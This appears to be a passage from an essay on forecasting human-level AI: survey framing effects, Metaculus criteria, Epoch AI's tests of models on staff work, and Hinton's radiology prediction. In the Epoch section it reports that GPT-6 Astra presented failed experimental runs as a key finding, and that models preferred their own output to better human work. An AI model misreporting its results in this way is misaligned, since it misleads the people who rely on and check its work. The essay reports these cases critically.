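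The format of the answer also had a large effect. Half the participants named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 years for occupations). For the milestone covering every task, the first format put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight. With the second format, half the people asked about occupations were not asked about any date after 2073. Their later forecasts come from the shape of the fitted curve, which is a good reason not to take 2116 literally.

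Other differences were much smaller. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. The forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In Cotra's model, with effective compute growing 2.3-fold a year, the threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about $10^{25}$ to move a date by 69 years.

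The gap is so large that many of the researchers probably had no settled date in mind before the survey and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. A journalist can truthfully report either that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people by 2047 or that they don't expect full automation until the next century, and which forecast is right matters a great deal to a school-leaver choosing a career.

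The survey is more useful for comparing answers to the same question over time. From 2022 to 2023, both dates moved earlier, and so did the dates for 21 of 32 narrower milestones. That is decent evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, though it doesn't show that either date is accurate.

Other surveys set a lower bar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when machines would outperform the median person paid to do each task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Machines could meet this definition without doing the hardest tenth of tasks, which may be the ones that delay "every task" the longest, and they are compared with the median worker rather than "human workers" in general. The survey's dates and those of Grace and colleagues are therefore forecasts of different milestones, even though both surveys use the name "HLMI".

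### What would settle the question?

Forecasting sites have to define milestones more precisely than surveys need to, because they score their users and so must decide whether a milestone has happened. They publish resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as answered. Metaculus has two well-known questions on general AI, and each requires a single system to pass four tests.

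| Question | What the system must do | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a text-only Turing test | Judges can't tell it from a person |
| | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | People score at least 90% |
| | Take the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | The 75th percentile of students |
| | Explore all 24 rooms of an Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge | None, but it may practise for at most 100 hours |
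| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | Judges who are trying to expose it can't |
| | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions | None measured |
| | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects | None, the score is fixed |
| | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems | None, the score is fixed |

Neither question mentions jobs. In June 2026 the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. That is 19 years before the survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task. Passing these four tests is far easier, so the gap is not evidence that the site's users are more optimistic than the researchers.

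The date also depends on the slowest test:

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

Which test is passed last may have little to do with ability. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web can hardly meet that limit, however good it is at mathematics. The Turing test has to be of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise such a test. Forecasters who read only the question's title will miss these obstacles, and some of the 1,700 people behind the forecast may well have read only that.

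People also argue about whether the criteria describe the right thing. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its author would not be willing to call the system that satisfies the stricter question a general intelligence. The author worried that a rigid system, unable to acquire truly new abilities, might still pass. With so few bets, the 76% means little, but the worry is sensible. When the author opened the market, the predicted range for the stricter question was 2026 to 2047. If such a system could pass, those dates could not be used to forecast broader automation.

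### A day's work at Epoch AI

By late 2026, models had passed several human baselines, including the one on ARC-AGI-3, so forecasters could check what followed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's new model "almost" a general intelligence, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He pointed out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

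Epoch AI tried a more demanding comparison by testing AI on the work of its own staff. In the first version, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave the best available agents some tasks from the researcher's own job. The agents failed every task, though the researcher expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

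In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff graded each result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper stresses that this score is a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements.

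A person still had to check everything. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In October, two models with similar index scores had received equal marks from the staff, so the index is of some use as a guide to this kind of work, but it can miss a large difference.

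Whether the models reached the human milestone also depended on which people they had to match. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company couldn't rely on them to catch these faults.

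A pass mark of 100% can hide progress for a long time. Suppose that a task has ten requirements and that a model meets each one independently with probability $p$. It meets all ten with probability $p^{10}$:

| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how a model could improve a great deal while still failing nearly every task, then begin to pass most of them after a much smaller improvement. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step.

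*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a different set of professional tasks, 206 of them in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first, but it was bad at software engineering. Even a test made of real work can't give a single answer to how close models are to replacing workers, because the result depends on which tasks are chosen.

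### When the scores were right

In mathematics, high scores and useful work have gone together. The survey's participants expected AI to prove theorems good enough for the top journals by about 2045 and to solve a famous open problem by about 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The survey's dates now look about 20 years too late.

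Mathematics suits this kind of prediction because the test resembles the work. A proof is either correct or not, whoever wrote it, and a proof of a new theorem is valuable by itself. By contrast, a chart made at Epoch AI can be correct and still fail because it buries its main point. High scores in mathematics also don't carry over to every other field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

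There are signs of progress in paid work too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is about six times the original rate, though clients would still reject more than four-fifths of its work.

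A newer model can also be more useful without replacing anybody, and a forecaster who looked only for tasks that AI can do alone would miss that gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and a script's speed is easy to measure, so the gain may be smaller on work that depends on judgment.

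### Ten years of predictions about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because he expected AI to make them obsolete soon. Ten years later, that advice has proved wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing fast. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts the growth in demand at 26% over the decade.

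These figures don't show how much of the work AI has taken over, since demand might have grown even faster without it. Some of the evidence people use is about a different job. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they are technicians, not radiologists.

Hinton's expectations for the technology itself have held up better. According to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some draft a preliminary interpretation. Dans reports that nearly all radiologists use AI every day. Wu argues that trainees still have to learn to read scans themselves, because doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

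Hinton's mistake was to predict when an occupation would end from progress on its most testable task. Epoch AI's results show that treating a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as the start of general automation would be the same mistake. Radiology may also help explain the survey. Perhaps people imagine something like reading a scan when they hear "task", and everything else a radiologist does when they hear "occupation". If so, the later date for occupations is partly sensible, even though the wording of the questions doesn't justify it.

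The opposite mistake is to treat radiologists' high pay as evidence that AI can't read scans, or Epoch AI's failed tasks as evidence that models have stopped improving. Employment is a late and indirect sign of what machines can do, because employers also need somebody to check the work, handle unusual cases and take responsibility. In 2023, the survey's participants most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated. Mathematicians still have jobs, but a forecaster who took that as evidence that AI can't do research mathematics would already be wrong.
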